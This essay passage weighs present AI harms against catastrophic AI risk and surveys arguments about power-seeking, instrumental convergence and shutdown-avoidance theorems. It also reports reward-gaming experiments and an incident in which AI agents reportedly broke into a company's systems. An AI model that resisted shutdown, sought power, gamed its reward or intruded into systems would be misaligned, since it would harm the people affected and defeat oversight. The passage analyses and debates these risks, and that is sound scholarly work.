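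But the calculation depends on the 1% figure, and critics doubt that anyone has a number like that. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, makes this case in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). One group of nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. A study of 89 people with unusually good forecasting records, together with other experts, put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The figures cover different outcomes and periods, but Véliz concludes from the spread that the forecasters are "clueless". She thinks the lower figure is probably closer, but that doesn't help her much. Since 0.38% of eight billion people is about 30 million, a critic who wants to argue that present harms are larger has to reject the estimates altogether.

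A better defence of certainty is that it lets people learn from their mistakes. The researchers who found racial bias in the hospital algorithm could correct it and measure the improvement. Nobody can measure whether the chance of extinction has fallen, so a funder could waste money for years trying to reduce it without finding out. This is a good argument, but it is about tractability.

The premise also fits some present harms better than others. Sexual deepfakes certainly hurt the people they show, but the newest audit found no clear racial gap in how language models judge job applicants.

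### Who can avoid the harm

A job applicant doesn't choose the employer's screening software, and a teenager can be the victim of a deepfake without ever using an image model. People in this position can't protect themselves by being careful, which is a good reason for the law to protect them. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google employee, challenged Hinton in May 2023 after he said that earlier critics' concerns were less existentially serious than his own. She replied, in effect, that present harms can be existential for the people who suffer them, and look minor only to someone rich enough to escape them.

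But nobody can opt out of a catastrophe either. Although Véliz has doubts about the forecasts, she compares tech executives to the bankers of 2008, who gambled with other people's lives more than their own. If powerlessness gives people a claim to protection, everyone a reckless laboratory endangers has that claim.

Critics can answer that powerful people have a selfish reason to prevent a catastrophe, since it would kill them too, but that biased software will rarely refuse them a loan. People harmed by AI today have fewer influential allies and need outside help more. This is a decent argument for putting present harms first because they are more neglected, but it assumes that powerful people judge their own danger correctly. Véliz suspects that many executives are too confident that their fortunes and bunkers will protect them.

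### Remedies that already exist

The strongest reason to put additional effort into present harms is that some of them are easy to fix. In one mortgage experiment, a short instruction to the model eliminated the gap in approvals. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in Undark in June 2023 that reducing present harms takes staff and money that shareholders would rather keep. He expected a campaign against extinction risk to cost the industry far less, and to produce "vague whitepapers", workshops led by philosophers and donations to sympathetic laboratories.

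That criticism is now outdated, because by autumn 2026 people worried about catastrophe were asking for licences, independent testing before release and legal authority to halt a project, as in Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. Nobody knows whether these measures would prevent a catastrophe, but they are as concrete as a rule on disclosing training data.

Harms that are easy to remedy don't always need more money, either. If a lender could fix its model in an afternoon but hasn't because nobody makes it check for faults, one enforcement order may achieve more than another year of research. Some harms have no good remedy, such as fake images that strangers have already saved, which nobody can recall. Tractability is therefore a reason to favour particular pieces of work on present harms, but not much of a reason to favour the whole category.

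### Rights and speculative gains

DAIR's reply calls for regulation that protects "the rights and interests of people", but it doesn't set out a theory of rights. Philosophers usually think of a right as blocking certain trade-offs. A surgeon may not kill one healthy patient and use her organs to save five others. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps" for this reason. On this view, a company can't excuse an AI system's discrimination against today's applicants by pointing to the diseases a later system might cure.

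Rights are much less useful for deciding how to divide a budget. A government doesn't discriminate against anyone by funding research on loss of control over AI instead of more hiring audits, though an objection based on rights has force if the government is already failing in its duty to protect job applicants.

Like the people AI is hurting now, those whom a catastrophe would kill have rights, including the right to life. Courts already enforce duties to guard against foreseeable disasters. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had violated the right to life after a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip killed 39 people. Experts had warned of the danger two years earlier, and the authorities had failed to act.

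The critics' best answer is that extinction by AI is speculative, whereas the experts in Istanbul inspected an actual rubbish tip and warned about a well-understood gas. A duty to guard against every danger that someone can imagine would have no limit. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that extinction by AI is an imaginary danger because a language model has no goals of its own. Researchers, he says, see a regularity in its output, call it a goal, and then reason as if that goal could cause the model to form new ones, such as avoiding being switched off.

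Seymour is right that the word "goal" can mislead, but his argument doesn't rule out the danger. In July 2026 agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, whether or not "goal" is the right word for what drove them. The break-in makes loss of control less speculative than it was in 2023, when Calo saw "no obvious path" from existing models to one that could evade every effort to contain it. It was still far less serious than extinction, and it doesn't show that anything worse will follow. But if rights apply only against dangers with enough evidence behind them, then whether they apply against loss of control depends on the evidence, which can change.

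### Learning to govern

Even someone who thinks preventing catastrophe comes first can accept the argument about institutions. To hold any AI company to account, a government needs the power to demand records, staff who can interpret them, courts that have settled who is liable, and penalties large enough to deter. Cases about bias and privacy help create all of these. An agency that has made a company hand over its training records in a discrimination case will know better how to demand the results of its safety tests.

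Lina Khan, who led the US Federal Trade Commission until 2025, points to Meta's record as a warning. In *Slippery slop*, she says that Meta began policing itself around 2018, and that jury trials have since revealed that it was concealing evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay American states between $12 billion and $17.1 billion over claims that it had knowingly made addictive products. Responding to the settlement in Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026), Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that governments can't rely on fines and lawsuits "after harms have already transpired" and need rules in advance.

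Governments have not always needed to master everyday harms before they could control other dangers. The United States brought nuclear materials under federal control in 1946, eighteen years before Congress passed a general ban on discrimination in employment. Officials may neglect bias because they don't care about it, and still act firmly on a danger that frightens them.

Skills gained from handling present harms may not all carry over to other AI risks. As the Common Dreams essay observes, insurance and compensation funds work only if someone can pay for the harm afterwards, and nobody can pay for an extinction. Getting better at compensating victims doesn't make courts better at stopping a dangerous release. The linguist Emily Bender, one of Gebru's co-authors, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. If she is right, regulators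 may learn very little about autonomous agents from their experience with face recognition.

The best reply is that regulators govern companies, and the same companies often create both present harms and catastrophic risks. OpenAI faces a lawsuit over a teenager's death and also built the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Khan wants enforcers to hold executives accountable for that attack under existing law, and Congress to consider mandatory testing and independent supervision. On this view, work on present harms and work on catastrophic risk need the same officials.

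The objection that time may be short is harder to answer. Britain's data regulator took more than three years to establish that it had the power to fine Clearview. If dangerous systems are five years away, institutions that learn from one lawsuit at a time may not be ready for them.

### The charge that extinction talk advertises AI

The political argument begins with the idea that warning about AI can also promote it. Calo wrote in 2023 that "Doomsaying is great marketing", because a technology that could end humanity must be powerful, and businesses and countries without it will worry about falling behind. Serazio makes much the same case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). Seymour borrows the term "criti-hype" from the scholar Lee Vinsel, who defined it as criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype".

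Gebru, talking to Duran (2026) in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, described warnings of AI catastrophe as a promise that "the good guys" will bring utopia if they control the machine, and a threat of apocalypse if anyone else does. She connected the warnings with the defence contracts that OpenAI and Anthropic want and their planned stock-market flotations.

Some of the people giving the warnings have left the AI companies, which makes it harder to dismiss the warnings as marketing. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of acting irresponsibly. In posts quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" and said that many executives sound more worried in private than in the press. The warnings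 may not even be good for sales. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, acknowledges that AI shares fell while the September warnings were in the news.

Gebru's version is also hard to disprove. She told Duran that the companies had been intensifying their rhetoric ahead of going public, and then that they were using it as an excuse not to go public. If both count as signs of the same motive, it isn't clear what evidence would count against it.

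The most careful critics don't accuse anyone of lying. Seymour accepts that Coxon believes what he says, and that Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who publicly backed him, does too. Calo thought most signatories of the 2023 extinction statement were sincere. Lennard considers the executives' beliefs beside the point, because the talk is convenient for them whether or not they believe it. A belief can spread through an industry because it flatters people and attracts investment, even if everyone who holds it is honest, and employees can still hold it after they resign.

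Insiders have partly confirmed this account. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's leaders "believe no one else will act responsibly" and so feel they must win the race themselves. Samuel Marks, who still works there, cited commercial incentives as well as the race. Their statements, from people who take the danger seriously, come close to the message Gebru describes.

Even so, a motive doesn't show that a claim is false. A firm that sells flood barriers profits when people fear floods, but its warning can still be checked by measuring the river. Self-interest is a good reason to discount testimony when listeners have nothing else to go on, but not to ignore a published experiment or an attack that outsiders have investigated. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* is scornful of people who put percentages on extinction, but it also says that critics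 who reflexively dismissed the September warnings were giving in too easily to their own assumptions.

Critics can also take the warnings at face value and still oppose the companies, as Current Affairs does in the title of *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*.

### Who counts as an expert

Critics also complain that talk of extinction makes the people who build AI the authorities on what should happen to it. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Ball was dismayed that so few journalists asked where the September claims came from. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade was "not unreasonable", and the presenter responded only with shock.

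Knowing how to train a language model doesn't make anyone an expert on pandemics or on how well governments cope with disasters. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the industry's claims, rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030 and thinks the constant talk of it has made things worse. But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) also defends Coxon against personal attacks. He sensibly regards Coxon as a credible witness to what people inside the two companies think, but considers some of his other claims outside his expertise.

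The people who build these systems have one real advantage, since they see unreleased models and internal test results. The critics' best reply is that developers should then let outsiders check their systems. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* noted that Anthropic had refused to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release. DAIR would go further and give a say to the people AI affects most. It also distrusts academic experts because, it says, many depend on Silicon Valley for money. Affected people know things about automated border controls that engineers don't, but they can't tell from that whether a future system will escape control.

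### Liability, and what the companies ask for

The last part of the charge is that talk about future superintelligence lets companies put off taking responsibility for their current products. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Two days later, Gebru told Democracy Now! that executives were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobbying to regulate themselves so that nobody could hold them "liable through existing laws".

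Khan explains that product liability law covers defective goods, negligence law covers carelessness, and consumer protection law covers unfair or deceptive practices. Several judges have already let lawsuits under these laws go forward against AI companies. Khan objects that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has instead asked the government for an exemption from competition law so that companies can agree to slow down. Gebru has a similar worry that treating AI mainly as a matter of national security takes decisions about it out of public debate. In a CNN interview summarised in Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she urged citizens to remember that they can act too.

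If executives do hope that extinction talk will protect them from the law, they are taking a risk. Someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the harm was foreseeable, which is easier when the defendant has publicly warned of it. The warnings have also led to demands for tougher rules. Anthropic reportedly warns investors in its draft prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The Common Dreams essay cites this as a reason to stop the company selling shares until Congress passes a licensing law.

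Critics can reply that people should look at what the companies ask for. TechCentral.ie reported that the leaders of several large technology companies, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, attended a G20 meeting at which the American government promoted a hands-off approach to AI rules. Attendance doesn't prove agreement, but anyone can compare a company's public warnings with its lobbying and its willingness to be tested. This makes the charge about liability the strongest part of the political argument, and people can assess it without estimating how likely extinction is.

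However, this is an argument against self-regulation, which many people who fear a catastrophe also oppose. It gives governments a good reason not to let companies write the rules, but it doesn't settle whether bias or loss of control should come first in the rules governments write. It also doesn't show that talk of extinction draws public attention away from present harms, which is a factual question that surveys can help to answer.

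### Was there ever a schism?

Accounts of the dispute often treat AI ethics and AI safety as two halves of a divided field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), for example, describes a "growing schism" between people who ought to be joining forces against commercial pressure. Bender has objected that "schism" gets the history wrong, because it implies the two were once united. In her view, scholars who study the harms of automation never shared a project with people who fear a rogue superintelligence, and the separate origins of the two fields support her.

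Bender's objection matters because calling the dispute a schism suggests that the two sides would normally be united and that both are to blame for the split. It also treats people who fear superintelligence as half of an established field, though Bender thinks they have yet to make their case. Gebru considers joining forces worse than unnatural. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*, she said her research on the movement to build human-level AI began with its connections to eugenics.

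Although the two traditions have separate histories, people in them can compete for the same regulator's time or cooperate when their interests align. Many people now entering either field had no part in its origins. Bender's account of that history is a good reason not to assume that the two belong together, but it doesn't show which should get additional funding.

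## The argument that catastrophic risks come first

People who put catastrophic risks first argue that extra money or effort would do more good preventing a catastrophe than reducing present harms. They reason that a catastrophe could be enormous, nobody could repair the damage afterwards, few people work on prevention, and some of that work is likely to help.

The argument comes largely from philosophers and computer scientists who study existential risk. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) explain how people could lose control of a very capable machine. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over the next century, well above his figures for nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Ord compared AI with other threats to humanity but not with present harms such as biased software. Anyone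 who wants to put catastrophic risk ahead of AI ethics has to compare it with those harms too.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists usually compare problems by their scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale and tractability together determine how much good extra effort would do. Neglectedness is mainly a clue to tractability, because the first people to work on a problem can pick the easiest useful jobs, which later arrivals may find already done. But people sometimes neglect a problem because they can't do anything about it, so neglectedness can be misleading.

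Research on AI safety is not obviously more neglected than research on AI ethics. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as a mixture. Their count leaves out preprints and company reports.

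Safety advocates can reply that equal effort is still disproportionate if one problem is a thousand times larger. That is true, but it makes neglectedness depend on scale. Someone who has already counted the lives at stake when measuring scale can't count them again as a separate reason to call the problem neglected.

Irreversibility adds some weight to the argument for putting catastrophic risks first. Societies usually make technology safer by trial and error, but nobody can learn from an extinction, so prevention has to work the first time, and people have to start on it before they have complete evidence. Some present harms are irreversible too, including the death of a teenager, but the survivors can still change the product and the law. Irreversibility is a reason to prepare early for a danger, but it isn't evidence that the danger is likely.

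### A case for people alive today

This argument can rest on the danger to people alive today, though many people associate it with concern for distant generations. Häggström still thinks the longtermist argument for AI safety is valid, but he has lost enthusiasm for using it in public. He finds it roundabout when he could simply say that AI might kill everyone now living, and he worries that it makes the danger sound less urgent.

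Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, make the case with cost-benefit methods that American agencies already use. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They combine Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war to get a risk of about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade.

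They then propose spending less than $400 billion over ten years on measures such as vaccines, protective equipment, pathogen monitoring, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They judge that this would cut the risk of a catastrophe during that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000.

A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five people in nine, so the cut would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the low end of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, for a total of $1.27 trillion. Discounting at the highest official rate reduces this to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would go to Americans alive today. The programme is therefore worth its cost to them even if the benefits to future generations are ignored.

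AI accounts for more than half of the 17%, but for at most $10 billion of the spending. On the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion of AI work would pay for itself if it had about one chance in 50,000 of preventing a catastrophe during the decade. That is a small chance, though Shulman and Thornley don't show separately that AI research would achieve it. The AI estimates they rely on date from 2020 to 2022. Ord's 10% isn't strictly an estimate of deaths, because it includes outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future.

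Passing a cost-benefit test doesn't make a programme the top priority. Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation, which counts only people alive today, gives a return of about $1.30 for each dollar. They get more than $20 with assumptions they consider more realistic. A cheap correction to a widely used lending model might return more per dollar than either estimate. They make a good case that governments should spend more on preventing catastrophes, but they don't compare that spending with work on present harms from AI.

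### Two programmes compared

Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 1% chance AI will kill all eight billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is then 80 million, which is the average if the same situation could play out many times.

Suppose a government can spend £10 million on either safety research or caseworkers to check the decisions of software that wrongly refuses people disability benefits. The caseworkers are certain to prevent 20,000 wrongful refusals. Suppose also that 100 wrongful refusals are as bad as one death.

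| Use of the £10 million | Result | Equivalent in lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research that works fairly well | Cuts the 1% risk by one thousandth | 80,000 |
| Safety research that barely works | Cuts the 1% risk by one millionth | 80 |
| Checks on benefit decisions | Prevents 20,000 wrongful refusals | 200 |

Both research programmes address the same danger, with the same number of lives at stake, and differ only in tractability. One does 400 times as much good as the benefit checks, and the other does less than half as much. Research that cut the risk by one part in 400,000 would do as much good as the checks.

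Even if each wrongful refusal were as bad as a death, the figure for the benefit checks would be 20,000, still well below the 80,000 expected lives saved by the better research programme. But if the chance of catastrophe were 0.001% instead of 1%, the research programme would save only 80 expected lives and do less good than the benefit checks. Someone who thinks the state owes each claimant a correct decision may also reject converting refusals into deaths at all.

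Even after spending the money, though, the government would struggle to tell which of the two kinds of research it had bought.

### Could AI ethics crowd out safety?

The clearest public claim that ethics takes attention from safety comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on catastrophic risk from AI. According to *Yudkowsky on AGI ethics*, he expected "ethical" discussion to be a "cheap, easy, attention-grabbing distraction" from the technical questions that decide whether things turn out well. He wrote that the ethics of building a bridge is to not have it fall down and kill people, and that the hard part is knowing how. A commenter on the post took him to mean discussions about the ethics of future, generally capable AI rather than bias in existing software, in which case he wasn't telling fairness researchers to stop.

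A stronger version of the claim rests on limited resources and doesn't require a low opinion of ethics. Regulators can hire only so many people who understand advanced models, a company's safety team has limited time before a release, and a legislature may pass only one major AI law in several years. Suppose a new agency has 50 inspectors, and the law requires them to check AI systems for bias, privacy, copyright, energy use and dangerous capabilities. Complaints about rejected job applications arrive every day from identifiable people with lawyers, while nobody complains about a catastrophe that hasn't happened. If ministers judge the agency by how many complaints it resolves, its managers will move inspectors to complaints until only two still check for dangerous capabilities. The wide mandate will then have made catastrophic risk a lower priority without anyone deciding that it matters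 less.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to a similar worry about research. Under their broad definition of AI safety, they say, funders would still support work on catastrophes whenever it promised to reduce harm the most, but would no longer favour it automatically. They suspect that other work would often reduce harm more. This answer works if funders compare projects on their merits, which the managers in the example never get to do. An agency could protect long-range work by giving it separate staff and a separate budget, without dropping anything else from the law. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose separate "ethics" and "safety" teams inside AI companies, and merging those teams is what someone worried about dilution would fear.

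### Demands that engineers can't act on

Roytburg and Miller describe, without endorsing, what they call the "Scoping Argument", the complaint that recommendations from AI ethics are often too vague to build into a system. An engineer told to make a lending model "just" can't tell when she has finished, but she can test whether approval rates for equally creditworthy men and women differ by more than one percentage point.

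Safety can look like an easier target than morality. *safe ai and moral ai*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, separates the two by pointing out that an AI system could cause mild inconvenience and still be safe, whereas one with a real chance of causing extinction is unsafe "on anyone's view". Yudkowsky prefers a similarly narrow challenge, which is to get an AI system to make two strawberries that are identical down to the cell without causing anything weird or disruptive. He thinks developers who need a complete theory of morality before they can do that safely have made a serious design mistake.

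But engineers can agree that extinction is bad and still have no test for whether a system will cause it. Whether a system works "without causing anything weird or disruptive" is as hard to check as whether it is "just", and Häggström, who wants more safety research, concedes that nobody has presented a convincing plan for aligning very capable AI with human values. Meanwhile, AI ethics researchers have produced many precise tests, including the hiring and lending audits. The scoping argument is a fair criticism of particular demands in either field, but a poor reason to rank one field above the other.

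Loose wording also often reflects a disagreement that engineers can't settle, such as whether a fair lender may consider an applicant's sex. Smith (2023) likewise argues in *An Academic Vision for AI Ethics* that engineers can supply the method for cost-benefit analysis but can't determine through engineering whether its way of valuing human life is right. Shulman and Thornley's figure of $7 million per life is an ethical choice of this kind, so the case for putting catastrophe first needs ethics too.

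Keeping discussions narrow can also harm safety. In *Power and Play* (2024), a study of how AI teams talk about ethics at work, one participant reported that some engineers dismiss a concern as "an edge case, that's never going to happen". A participant interested in "dystopian" themes from science fiction said she probably wouldn't raise them in an ethical impact review, because they wouldn't seem applicable. A team that discusses only what it can act on soon will leave out speculative catastrophes as well as vague appeals to justice.

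Technical specialists also miss things. When the British government said it needed more technical experts to make AI safe, a post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute replied that expert engineers can't design a safe car without people who know what different human bodies can withstand. That is a good reason not to staff the whole agency with technical specialists, though it could still have a small technical unit for catastrophic risk.

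### Would a very capable AI seek power?

All this assumes that the risk of catastrophe is large enough to matter. Häggström argues that it is, starting from the claim that people can build, perhaps quite soon, machines far better than themselves at the skills needed to take over the world. He argues that unless developers make sure such a machine's goals are compatible with human welfare, it may have very different goals and put those first.

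He relies on two ideas from Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that machines with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones. A machine will usually be more likely to achieve its final goal, whatever that is, if it stays switched on, gains resources and hides its intentions from anyone who might stop it.

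The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has turned this reasoning into six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. Developers will be able to build powerful AI systems that plan and act, at a cost they can afford.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than systems that merely look attractive to deploy.
4. Some systems with the wrong goals will seek power over people.
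5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that supporters haven't justified the step from saying that power is useful to predicting catastrophe. It is easy to show that power would help an agent with most goals. It is harder to show that the agent will seek power, and harder still to show that it will seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument works only if machines don't care about such things, or care far too little.

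Safety researchers often point to experiments in which AI systems learned the wrong goal. One system was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another was trained to open chests with keys, but learned to collect the keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand instructions much better. He told GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

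That exchange is weak evidence because a model can describe the right action in a conversation and still do something else during a long task. GPT-4o was also far less capable than the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026. Häggström addressed the underlying idea when he told earlier critics that a machine can know that people think killing is wrong without caring about it. Thorstad could reply that developers train models to act on moral reasons as well as recite them, so the dispute depends on how well that training works.

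### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to put the argument on a mathematical footing. The best-known result comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues, who in 2021 studied an idealised agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which is subtracted because power concerns only the future. E averages over the rewards the agent might have, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Roughly, an agent has power if it is in a good position to get whatever it may want.

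Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options give an agent at least as much power as states with fewer, under most ways of assigning the rewards. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter one of nine rooms and stay there, and each of the ten outcomes has a different value. Shutdown is the best outcome in only a tenth of the possible assignments of those values, so in the other nine-tenths the agent does best to avoid it. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from switching them off, and conjecture that they would also tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

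Thorstad doesn't dispute the proofs, but he objects that resisting an off switch is not the same as taking over the world, and that Turner and colleagues offer little argument for the conjecture that would connect the two. Power as they define it is also harmless in itself, since an agent that wanted to save whales would seek it too.

He then replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland has more options than the rooms, so by the same theorem most assignments of reward now favour going there. If that predicts what agents will do, developers have an easy way to retire them. If a sensible agent would instead see Dreamland as much the same as being switched off, counting options is not a good guide to behaviour.

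Thorstad's most important objection is that training doesn't give a system its values at random. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and listing more crimes he could commit against her doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Likewise, the number of possible harmful goals doesn't mean that a trained system will probably have one.

These objections seriously weaken the claim that intelligent machines would seek to dominate humanity almost whatever their goals. But Thorstad argues only that the leading arguments fail to establish this, not that the danger is negligible. In the comparison with benefit refusals, a 1% chance that an advanced system takes control of the world would be enough to put catastrophe first, even if most such systems never tried. Someone making this case still needs a reason to put the chance at 1% and not one in a million, and forecasters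 who based their estimates on instrumental convergence should now have less confidence in them.

AI could also help people start a pandemic or a war even if it has no goals of its own. Thorstad's objections don't rule out this route to catastrophe, but it calls for different remedies. Vaccines, for example, help against an engineered virus but not against a machine that resists being switched off.

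Thorstad thinks that the political attention to existential risk, such as Britain's 2023 summit and a California bill, requires a correspondingly strong argument. He notes that the Future of Life Institute alone has received more than $600 million. But if his doubts persuade a funder, AI ethics won't necessarily benefit, because he mentions poverty, global health and climate change as causes that would become more attractive.

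### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

Some people accept the arithmetic but still distrust the conclusion. The weaker research programme in the comparison cuts a 1% risk by a millionth, so it has one chance in 100 million of preventing the catastrophe. Its 80 expected lives saved are an average over almost certain failure and an extremely unlikely success. Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. However little you believe him, he can raise the promised reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

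Shulman and Thornley warn that if governments treated the loss of all future generations as overwhelmingly bad, they would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people now for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. Their proposal avoids this problem because it relies on a one-in-a-thousand chance of success and counts benefits to people alive today. It would lower each American's risk of death over the decade by about 5.5 in 10,000, and officials routinely put a price on reductions of about one in 10,000.

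The comparison with ordinary safety rules is limited. A crash barrier that saves one driver in a million will almost certainly save somebody if ten million people drive past it, whereas a programme against extinction saves everyone or makes no difference. The two are equally valuable to a person whose own risk falls by the same amount, but very different to a funder who wants to be confident of achieving something, and the arithmetic does not show that this wish is irrational.

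It seems more sensible for a funder to judge a whole programme at once than to ignore any chance below some threshold, because a thousand small projects might each fall below the threshold and together be well worth funding. It also seems sensible to be suspicious when a programme's case rests on a probability that nobody can distinguish from zero.

### Does anyone know which work lowers the risk?

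Even a large risk gives no reason to fund work that doesn't reduce it. Häggström reports that many safety researchers no longer think solving the technical problem of alignment is enough, and believe that society may also have to slow AI development. A funder who agrees with them about the danger may still not know whether to fund technical alignment research or a campaign to slow AI development.

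Some of the work could backfire. Methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful to customers, which could speed up the race to build stronger models. In the invented comparison, research that raised the risk by a millionth would cause 80 expected deaths. Restraint can backfire too. Shulman and Thornley point out that the developers who most underestimate the dangers are the most likely to deploy a system, so a careful company that holds back may leave the decision to a careless one.

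Measuring progress is also difficult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that technical work is much easier to do and assess on systems that already exist. Researchers who claim that this work will prevent a future catastrophe have to assume that its lessons carry over, for instance that a method for supervising models that only write text will also work on very different ones. Roytburg and Miller mention that critics use the term "safetywashing" for treating benchmark scores as a stand-in for safety. A developer can improve a score without making a catastrophe any less likely.

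Supporters can answer that not knowing what works is a reason to pay for research into it. That is reasonable as long as the research can show which methods work better. Otherwise, a funder could use the same answer to justify any amount of spending indefinitely.

It is more convincing to favour measures that would be worth having even if the catastrophe never came. Shulman and Thornley do this for pandemics. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century, which suggests a risk of 1% a year. Measures that cut this risk by a fifth would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year, and this calculation doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented.

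For AI, the nearest equivalent is probably work on keeping agents within the limits their developers set. Companies can count how often agents escape those limits, and every escape they prevent protects somebody now, though success with existing agents wouldn't prove that the same methods will work on far more capable ones. This is the easiest kind of safety work to defend, but it would be worth funding for present harms alone, so a funder can support it without deciding that catastrophic risks come first.

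## The argument that the two should not be ranked

Some people see no need to put either present harms or catastrophic risks first, for three main reasons. The first is that both kinds of harm have the same causes, such as commercial races and secretive companies, so the same remedies would reduce both. The second is that present harms could themselves add up to a catastrophe. The third is that AI mainly worsens weaknesses societies already have, so governments should make societies better at coping with shocks of every kind. A person can accept any of these arguments without the others, and some of the people who make them still set priorities.

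### Shared causes

Competition, secrecy and weak accountability can make both discrimination and cyberattacks more likely. Suppose a company learns that a rival will release a new model in March, so it brings its own release forward from June and cuts testing from twelve weeks to three. Its testers no longer have time to check whether the model treats loan applicants unequally, or whether it would help someone break into a bank's computers. Nobody outside the company can find out what the testers skipped, and the company will pay for the damage only if a victim can prove that the model caused it.

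Researchers in both fields recognise these causes. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,775 papers from the two largest AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. It finds that researchers in both fields worry about models that nobody can interpret, undisclosed training data, misleading benchmarks and poorly coordinated regulation. A few papers deal seriously with both fields, and about one in seven of these discusses races between developers. These papers largely agree that competition undermines precautions, and disagree mainly about whether companies and governments can make credible promises to cooperate.

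The two kinds of harm can also share a technical cause when developers give a system the wrong target. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs and the tomato-watering system with a bucket over its head both scored well on the measure their developers had chosen but served the developers' purpose poorly. Someone who learns to spot a bad target in hospital software may well be able to spot one in an autonomous agent.

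Other harms don't fit the pattern. A pupil who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate isn't competing with anyone, and a government that uses AI to plan a war may face no commercial pressure. Even when two harms share a cause, people may still have to choose how to divide resources between them. Smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease, so discouraging it helps prevent both, but a hospital must still decide how many cancer specialists and cardiologists to hire.

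### Assessing a risk and the politics of risk

*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) points out that companies routinely manage very different risks at the same time. It imagines a chemical company that could have a spill tomorrow and whose carbon-intensive business may not survive in the long run. Sensible directors would work on preventing spills while planning a different business. They would chart each risk by its likelihood and impact, and match their effort to the result. In the paper's own chart, which is purely illustrative, runaway AI is unlikely but has a very high impact, while bias is extremely likely but has a lower impact.

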